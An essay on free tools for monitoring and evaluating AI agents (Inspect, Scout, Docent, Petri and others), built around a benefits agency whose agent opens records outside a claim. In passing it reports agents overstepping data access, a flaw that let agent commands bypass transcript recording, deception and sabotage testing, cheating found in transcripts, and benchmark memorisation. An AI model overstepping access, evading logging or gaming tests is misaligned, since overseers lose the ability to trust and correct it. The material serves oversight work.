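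Monitoring data passes through six stages on its way to a decision: capture, standardise, analyse, interpret, present and act. A reasonable guess is that most tools support capture or analysis and few support the last three stages. Seven free tools and standards provide a rough test.

### One problem, seven tools

The benefits agency's claims agent sometimes opens the record of someone unconnected with the claim. To study the problem, the agency needs logs that show which records the agent opened. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, publishes naming conventions for AI logs, including names for the model, the tools an agent calls, and the number of tokens (word fragments) it reads and writes. If two vendors follow the conventions, the agency can search both sets of logs with the same query.

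The conventions are free under the Apache 2.0 licence, but an engineer has to build them into each system, and the agency needs separate software to view the logs. In 2025 the project still labelled the AI conventions as in development, so names could change. Recording full messages is optional because they may contain private data. With that option off, a log might show that the agent looked up a record at 10:14 but not whose record it was.

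Once the agency has full transcripts, it could search them with Inspect Scout, which the UK's AISI built with the non-profit Meridian Labs. According to the documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, Scout reads transcripts from several logging products. An engineer writes a "scanner", a small program that checks every transcript for one thing. A simple scanner looks for words such as "password". A more flexible one asks a language model a question, such as "Does the agent open the record of anyone outside this claim?" The scanner stores the answer with an explanation and references to the relevant messages. Staff see the results in a viewer and can open the transcript behind each answer.

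Caseworkers could help test a scanner without writing code, because they can label transcripts by hand in the viewer and Scout then compares the scanner's answers with theirs. But a scanner that does well on an even mix of bad and harmless sessions can still raise mostly false alarms in real traffic, where bad sessions are rare.

Docent, made by the research non-profit Transluce, is better suited to finding out why the agent opens the wrong records. The user asks a question, and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs programs) plans how to answer it. For 100 transcripts, the plan might have one language model summarise each transcript and another sort the summaries into categories. The screen shows the steps, the prompts and tables of results. The agency might learn that most wrong look-ups involve two applicants with the same name, which could suggest an inexpensive fix.

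In Docent's documentation, Transluce warns that a language model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even when it isn't valid. It also states that each query returns at most 10,000 rows, so an analyst who wanted all 10,094 of December's flags would have to fetch them in parts or lose 94. Elsewhere, Transluce notes that each step can cite only the items it received directly. So in the example, the categories could cite the summaries but not the transcripts behind them, although a reader can trace the rest of the path through the plan.

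Inspect and Petri create new tests instead of searching existing logs. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*, an engineer using the tool supplies questions with target answers, a "solver" that puts them to the model, and a "scorer" that marks the replies. A viewer then shows the overall score and each exchange. The agency could test its agent on 200 made-up claims from applicants who share a name. Inspect's MIT licence permits almost any reuse. The package listing, the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), labels it beta software for researchers and developers.

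Petri tests how a model behaves in conversation. According to Anthropic, which launched it in October 2025, users describe a scenario in ordinary language. An "auditor" model acts out the scenario with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript from 0 to 1 for traits such as deception. In one scenario from Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the auditor plays someone near the start of a manic episode who wants support for destructive plans.

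A caseworker could write a scenario too: "You want to know whether your sister's claim succeeded. Persuade the assistant to look it up." This is one of the few places where officials can put their own knowledge directly into the software. Someone with technical skills would still have to start the test from a command line and choose the three models. The scores also need explaining, since a deception score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model deceives people 70% of the time.

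Before buying a product, the agency could look at test results that others have published. Every Eval Ever offers a common format for such results, a community collection of them, and converters for the output of Inspect and other test software. Auto-BenchmarkCards describes the tests themselves. According to Reuel and colleagues, it gathers text from catalogues, code repositories and papers, uses a language model to turn the text into a structured description, and checks the description for factual consistency. Both feed data into the Evaluation Cards platform.

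| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What it takes to run | Main stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Activity of a running system | Logs with common field names | An engineer for each system | Capture, standardise |
| Inspect | Test questions and a model | Scores and a log of every answer | Python, a command line and access to a model | Capture, analyse |
| Inspect Scout | Transcripts and a question | An answer for each transcript, with references | The same | Standardise, analyse |
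| Docent | Agent transcripts and a question | Tables, categories and a report | An account and a coding agent | Analyse, interpret |
| Petri | A scenario in ordinary language | Conversations with scores | A command line and access to three models | Capture, analyse |
| Every Eval Ever | Test results in different formats | Records in one format | Someone to convert the results | Standardise |
| Auto-BenchmarkCards | Papers and catalogues | Descriptions of benchmarks | An engineer and a language model | Standardise, interpret |

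### The missing reader

The guess about clustering is only partly right. There are more tools for standardisation than expected and at least two for interpretation, and most of the programs display their results on a screen. None of the seven covers the action stage. The more important gap is that even the tools that interpret results address engineers' questions rather than those of public officials.

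Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* lists three uses: improving the software around an agent, training models, and building better benchmarks. The last step in the UK AI Security Institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, "Use your results", describes two: fixing immediate problems and doing further research. Petri's guide to interpreting results explains how to read the log and the judge's scores. An engineer who learns that shared names cause most wrong look-ups can start fixing the problem, but the agency head also needs to know how many people it affects and what suspending the agent would cost.

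Reuel and colleagues compared 15 earlier reporting formats and tools and found none with separate presentations for different audiences. They made the comparison to support their own platform, which does have separate presentations, but the documentation of these seven tools gives no reason to doubt their finding. The EvalEval Coalition wrote a guide to that platform for policymakers, which is rare, and warns in it that the platform can't replace an audit.

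The action stage may need less new software than the table suggests. Agencies already have systems that track contracts, cases and deadlines. The main thing missing is a link between those systems and the monitoring data that would, for example, remind the agency head when confirmed errors pass the level at which she promised to act.

Seven tools are a small sample, and they include no commercial products. The NIST workshops offer broader evidence. Rao and colleagues describe a fast-growing market for commercial and open-source monitoring tools, but workshop participants said trusted standards were lacking and did not know where to find vetted tools. One participant asked whether third-party products existed and then asked, "Has anyone assessed them?"

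A directory doesn't show how well a tool works. The OECD's *Inspect*, an entry in a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes what Inspect does but reports no test of its performance. Automatic ratings can mislead. depscope's *inspect-scout*, a page on a site that rates software packages, gives Scout 78 out of 100 and calls it "safe to use". The score combines maintenance, popularity, security, maturity and community. A package could get full marks on all five and still contain a scanner that misses most of the misbehaviour it is meant to detect.

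Workshop participants also explained why a general monitoring product is hard to build. Different uses need different metrics, and one participant complained that the lack of a standard way to calculate them prevents "easy platform capabilities for monitoring". The benefits agency counts wrongly opened records, while the company in the warehouse case would count break-outs. The same software can do the arithmetic for both, but somebody has to define what counts as a wrongly opened record.

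That takes experts, and participants found them hard to hire and existing employees hard to train. One participant warned that organisations without enough experts could develop blind spots and become overconfident. A well-designed screen could make the overconfidence worse, because an official may assume that anything it doesn't show isn't happening.

Log capture is also less complete than the number of tools suggests. Parts of one AI system often run on different machines or belong to different companies, so each party may hold only some of the logs. Rao and colleagues held their workshops in spring 2025, before Petri existed, so some of the complaints may be out of date. But *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from AISI, CAISI and others, found that the field had no unified, standardised approach.

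### What open code can and cannot fix

OpenUK's *Case study UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that AISI made Inspect open source to build trust and encourage people to take part. Anyone can check how the software reaches a score and read the record of its changes. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) records that a version from October 2026 corrected two scorers that had awarded full marks whenever the target answer became blank during processing. People who had used those scorers could find out and repeat their tests, whereas customers of a closed product might never hear of such an error.

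An open-source scanner is no use to a regulator that has no right to see a company's confidential logs. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and companies may also have promised privacy to their business customers.

To get around this, the regulator could send its scanner to the company, which would run it and return the counts and a random sample of flagged sessions. The company could leave out some of its logs. To detect that, the regulator could use test accounts to create a few sessions that the scanner should flag, then check whether they appear in the results.

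Shared formats also let agencies combine their records and learn from one another's incidents, but they need steady upkeep. Inspect had at least 11 releases between 6 and 31 October 2026, and four of them included changes that could stop existing tests from working. According to the notes for another release, results may shift for some tests that combine text with images. An official who compares a score from September with one from November needs the software version next to each, because a change in the test software could otherwise look like a change in the model.

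Public tools can also reduce dependence on the companies under scrutiny. Anthropic gave its AI testing tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs so that people would see the tool's results as neutral. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the transfer on 8 May. Anthropic says AISI had already made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research.

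An agency that uses open-source tools can still depend on an AI company for the model that reads the transcripts. Meridian Labs' sample commands use an OpenAI model to scan logs in Scout, and its *Running Audits* uses one of Anthropic's Claude models as the auditor in Petri. An agency that copied the Scout example to check an OpenAI product would send the evidence to OpenAI and rely on OpenAI's model to judge it. Inspect also works with models that run on an agency's own machines, which keeps the logs private, but the agency would have to check separately how accurately those models read the logs.

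Inspect, Scout and Petri now rely on Meridian Labs for at least part of their development. If Meridian Labs closed, the tools' licences would let others continue the work, but someone would have to fund it.

A government with little money can get open-source software without a licence fee, but it must still pay for a language model to read the transcripts. Transluce says a single agent transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If each of the benefits agency's 10,094 flagged sessions contained 200,000 tokens, and a language model cost $1 per million tokens, reading them all once would cost about $2,000. Reading all one million sessions would cost $200,000 every month.

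Someone must also host the software. *Running Scout Scans* describes METR's setup, which uses a cluster of machines, a managed gateway to language models and a central store for results. A ministry with two IT staff could hardly copy it. Docent is easier to use through Transluce's website, but then the logs leave the agency. One page of Docent's documentation gives instructions for self-hosting, but another calls this "not a generally supported path today" and invites organisations with sensitive data to arrange a deployment. An agency should agree on hosting with Transluce before it plans to rely on the public code.

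Hosts have to install updates too. An October release of Inspect fixed a flaw that let agents' commands bypass transcript recording. If a ministry installed the software in September and did not update it, commands could still be missing from the transcripts it uses as evidence.

Public tests are also vulnerable to gaming. NIST's participants raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. If a model has memorised the answers to 30 of 100 published questions and can answer 60% of the others, it will score about 72% on the public test and 60% on new questions of the same difficulty. The remedy is to publish the code and keep some questions private. Petri makes this fairly easy, because an institute can write new scenarios without changing the program. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, but these are public, so model developers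 can read them too.

### The work of maintenance

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes eight months of maintaining a collection of more than 70 tests for Inspect. The maintainers organised contributors into managed groups, introduced quality checks so that others could reproduce the results, and worked on statistical questions such as how often to repeat a test. They concluded that such a repository needs specialised infrastructure, statistical rigour and community coordination beyond what ordinary software projects require. The paper is the maintainers' own account, so it can't show whether another team would have needed less effort. The collection has since grown to over 200 tests, according to the UK AI Security Institute.

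How often to repeat a test has a direct effect on cost. With *n* questions and *K* attempts at each, the standard error of a model's average score is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{v_b + v_w/K}{n}}$$

Here *v*<sub>b</sub> measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and *v*<sub>w</sub> measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose they are 0.15 and 0.10. With 100 questions and one attempt at each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Making ten attempts at each question reduces it to 4 points but costs ten times as much. Using 200 questions once each reduces it to about 3.5 points and only doubles the cost. Adding questions is often a better use of money than repeating them, but people have to write and check the new ones.

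Governments can share some of this work. NIST reports that CAISI worked with Scout's developers on the tool's features. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how CAISI had run too many tests for people to read every transcript, so it used Inspect to build a system in which language models looked for cheating. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both have skilled engineers. AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* announces a playbook to accompany Inspect, which suggests that outsiders need more than the code.

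### DHIS2, a precedent from public health

Health ministries have for many years used open-source software to turn scattered records into reports for officials. One such program, DHIS2 (District Health Information Software 2), grew out of a project in South Africa after apartheid, and a team at the University of Oslo leads its development. Clinics enter counts, such as the number of malaria cases or vaccinations, and the software adds them up by district and displays them as tables, charts and maps.

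More than 70 low- and middle-income countries use DHIS2. When Covid-19 reached Sri Lanka in early 2020, local developers adapted it to track travellers, and other countries reused their work. So governments with small budgets can share and improve public software on a large scale. The code is free, but the system depends on continued funding from donors, including Norway's aid agency and the Global Fund. Countries also need servers, training and local technical staff.

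The evidence that DHIS2 has spread is much stronger than the evidence that officials use its data. *Routine use of DHIS2 data* (Byrne and Sæbø, 2022) reviewed published studies and found few detailed accounts of how people used the data in practice. Officials may still use the data, since routine decisions rarely lead to a research paper. But counts of countries or logins can't show that DHIS2 changed any decisions.

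*Improving quality and use of data through data-use workshops* (Braa, Heywood and Sahay, 2012) describes health managers in Zanzibar who didn't trust their data and so didn't use it, which left its errors uncorrected. Regular workshops in which district teams presented their figures and questioned one another's helped break this cycle. The researchers had close ties to the project behind the software and had no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed. Still, the finding suggests that quarterly meetings could be a cheap addition to any AI dashboard, with agency heads presenting their own error figures and explaining them to colleagues who run similar systems.

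The comparison with health has limits. A ministry can usually require its clinics to report, but developers hold most AI logs. International bodies have also spent decades agreeing on what counts as a case of malaria, and similar software for AI incidents would first need common definitions.

### What a tool for officials would have to do

Much of a useful tool for officials could be simple. To estimate how many wrongly opened records the monitor caught in December, the benefits agency needed only the number of flags, the size of the random sample and the number of confirmed cases. A small program could calculate the range for that estimate from those three figures. It would not hold any confidential transcripts, so it would be much easier to host than Scout or Docent.

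| What the tool must do | What existing software offers | What someone would have to build |
|---|---|---|
| Ask which decision the official faces before showing any figures | Nothing in the seven tools | A form for the options, their costs and the deadline |
| Import figures without making staff type them again | Scout's importers and Every Eval Ever's format | Common fields for monitoring counts and incidents |
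| Turn flags into an estimated number of real cases, with a range | Standard statistical code | A check that staff chose the sample at random |
| Refuse invalid comparisons | Version numbers in the logs | A rule that breaks a trend line when the monitor changes |
| Link each statement to its evidence | The links in Scout and Docent | Links that survive several rounds of summary and hide personal data |
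| Record the decision, the reason and the review date | The agency's own case system | A connection to the monitoring data |

Reuel and colleagues point out that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, so automatic import is important. Engineers could build some of the display by adapting Inspect's viewer, which lets them customise how results appear. A language model might draft the text around the figures, but ordinary code should do the calculations, because anyone can rerun it and get the same answer.

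When the vendor updates its monitor, the tool should break the trend line, display the reason, and prompt staff to run the old version on a sample of the new sessions. Otherwise the agency head might cancel the planned limits on the agent because of a drop in flags that the update caused.

If nobody has checked how many cases the monitor misses, the screen should show "not measured" as prominently as it shows the estimate, because an empty space or a zero would look reassuring.

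### Testing the tool on officials

A fair test would compare the tool with a one-page brief containing the same facts. If the comparison group received only raw logs, researchers would credit the tool for information that a careful writer could have supplied on paper. Researchers could randomly assign officials to the tool or the brief and give each official six invented cases. A panel of specialists and experienced officials would agree beforehand on the best decision in each case.

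In about half the test cases, the best decision should be to change nothing, because otherwise a tool that made everything look alarming would score well. One test case should include a change of monitor, and another should include a sample that reviewers chose because the sessions looked suspicious. Since officials can pick the right option by luck, they should also give a likely range for the number of real cases and name one important thing that nobody has measured.

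The trial wouldn't have to be very large. If 50% of decisions are correct with the brief and 70% with the tool, researchers would need about 93 independent decisions in each group for the conventional 80% chance of detecting the difference. Six decisions by one official are not independent. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the trial would need twice as many decisions (1 + (6 − 1) × 0.2 = 2), or 31 officials per group. If the tool raised correct decisions only to 60%, the trial would need about 130 officials per group, which may be more than one state could recruit.

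Even if the tool does well in a trial, busy officials may not keep using it. To test this, several agencies could adopt it in random order, a few each quarter, so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Researchers could count how often officials decide by the deadline, record a reason, and return to the decision on the review date. Logins would be a poor measure, because staff can open a screen every morning without reading it. The agencies should also keep reading a random sample of sessions during the rollout to find out whether the AI agent opens fewer off-limits records.
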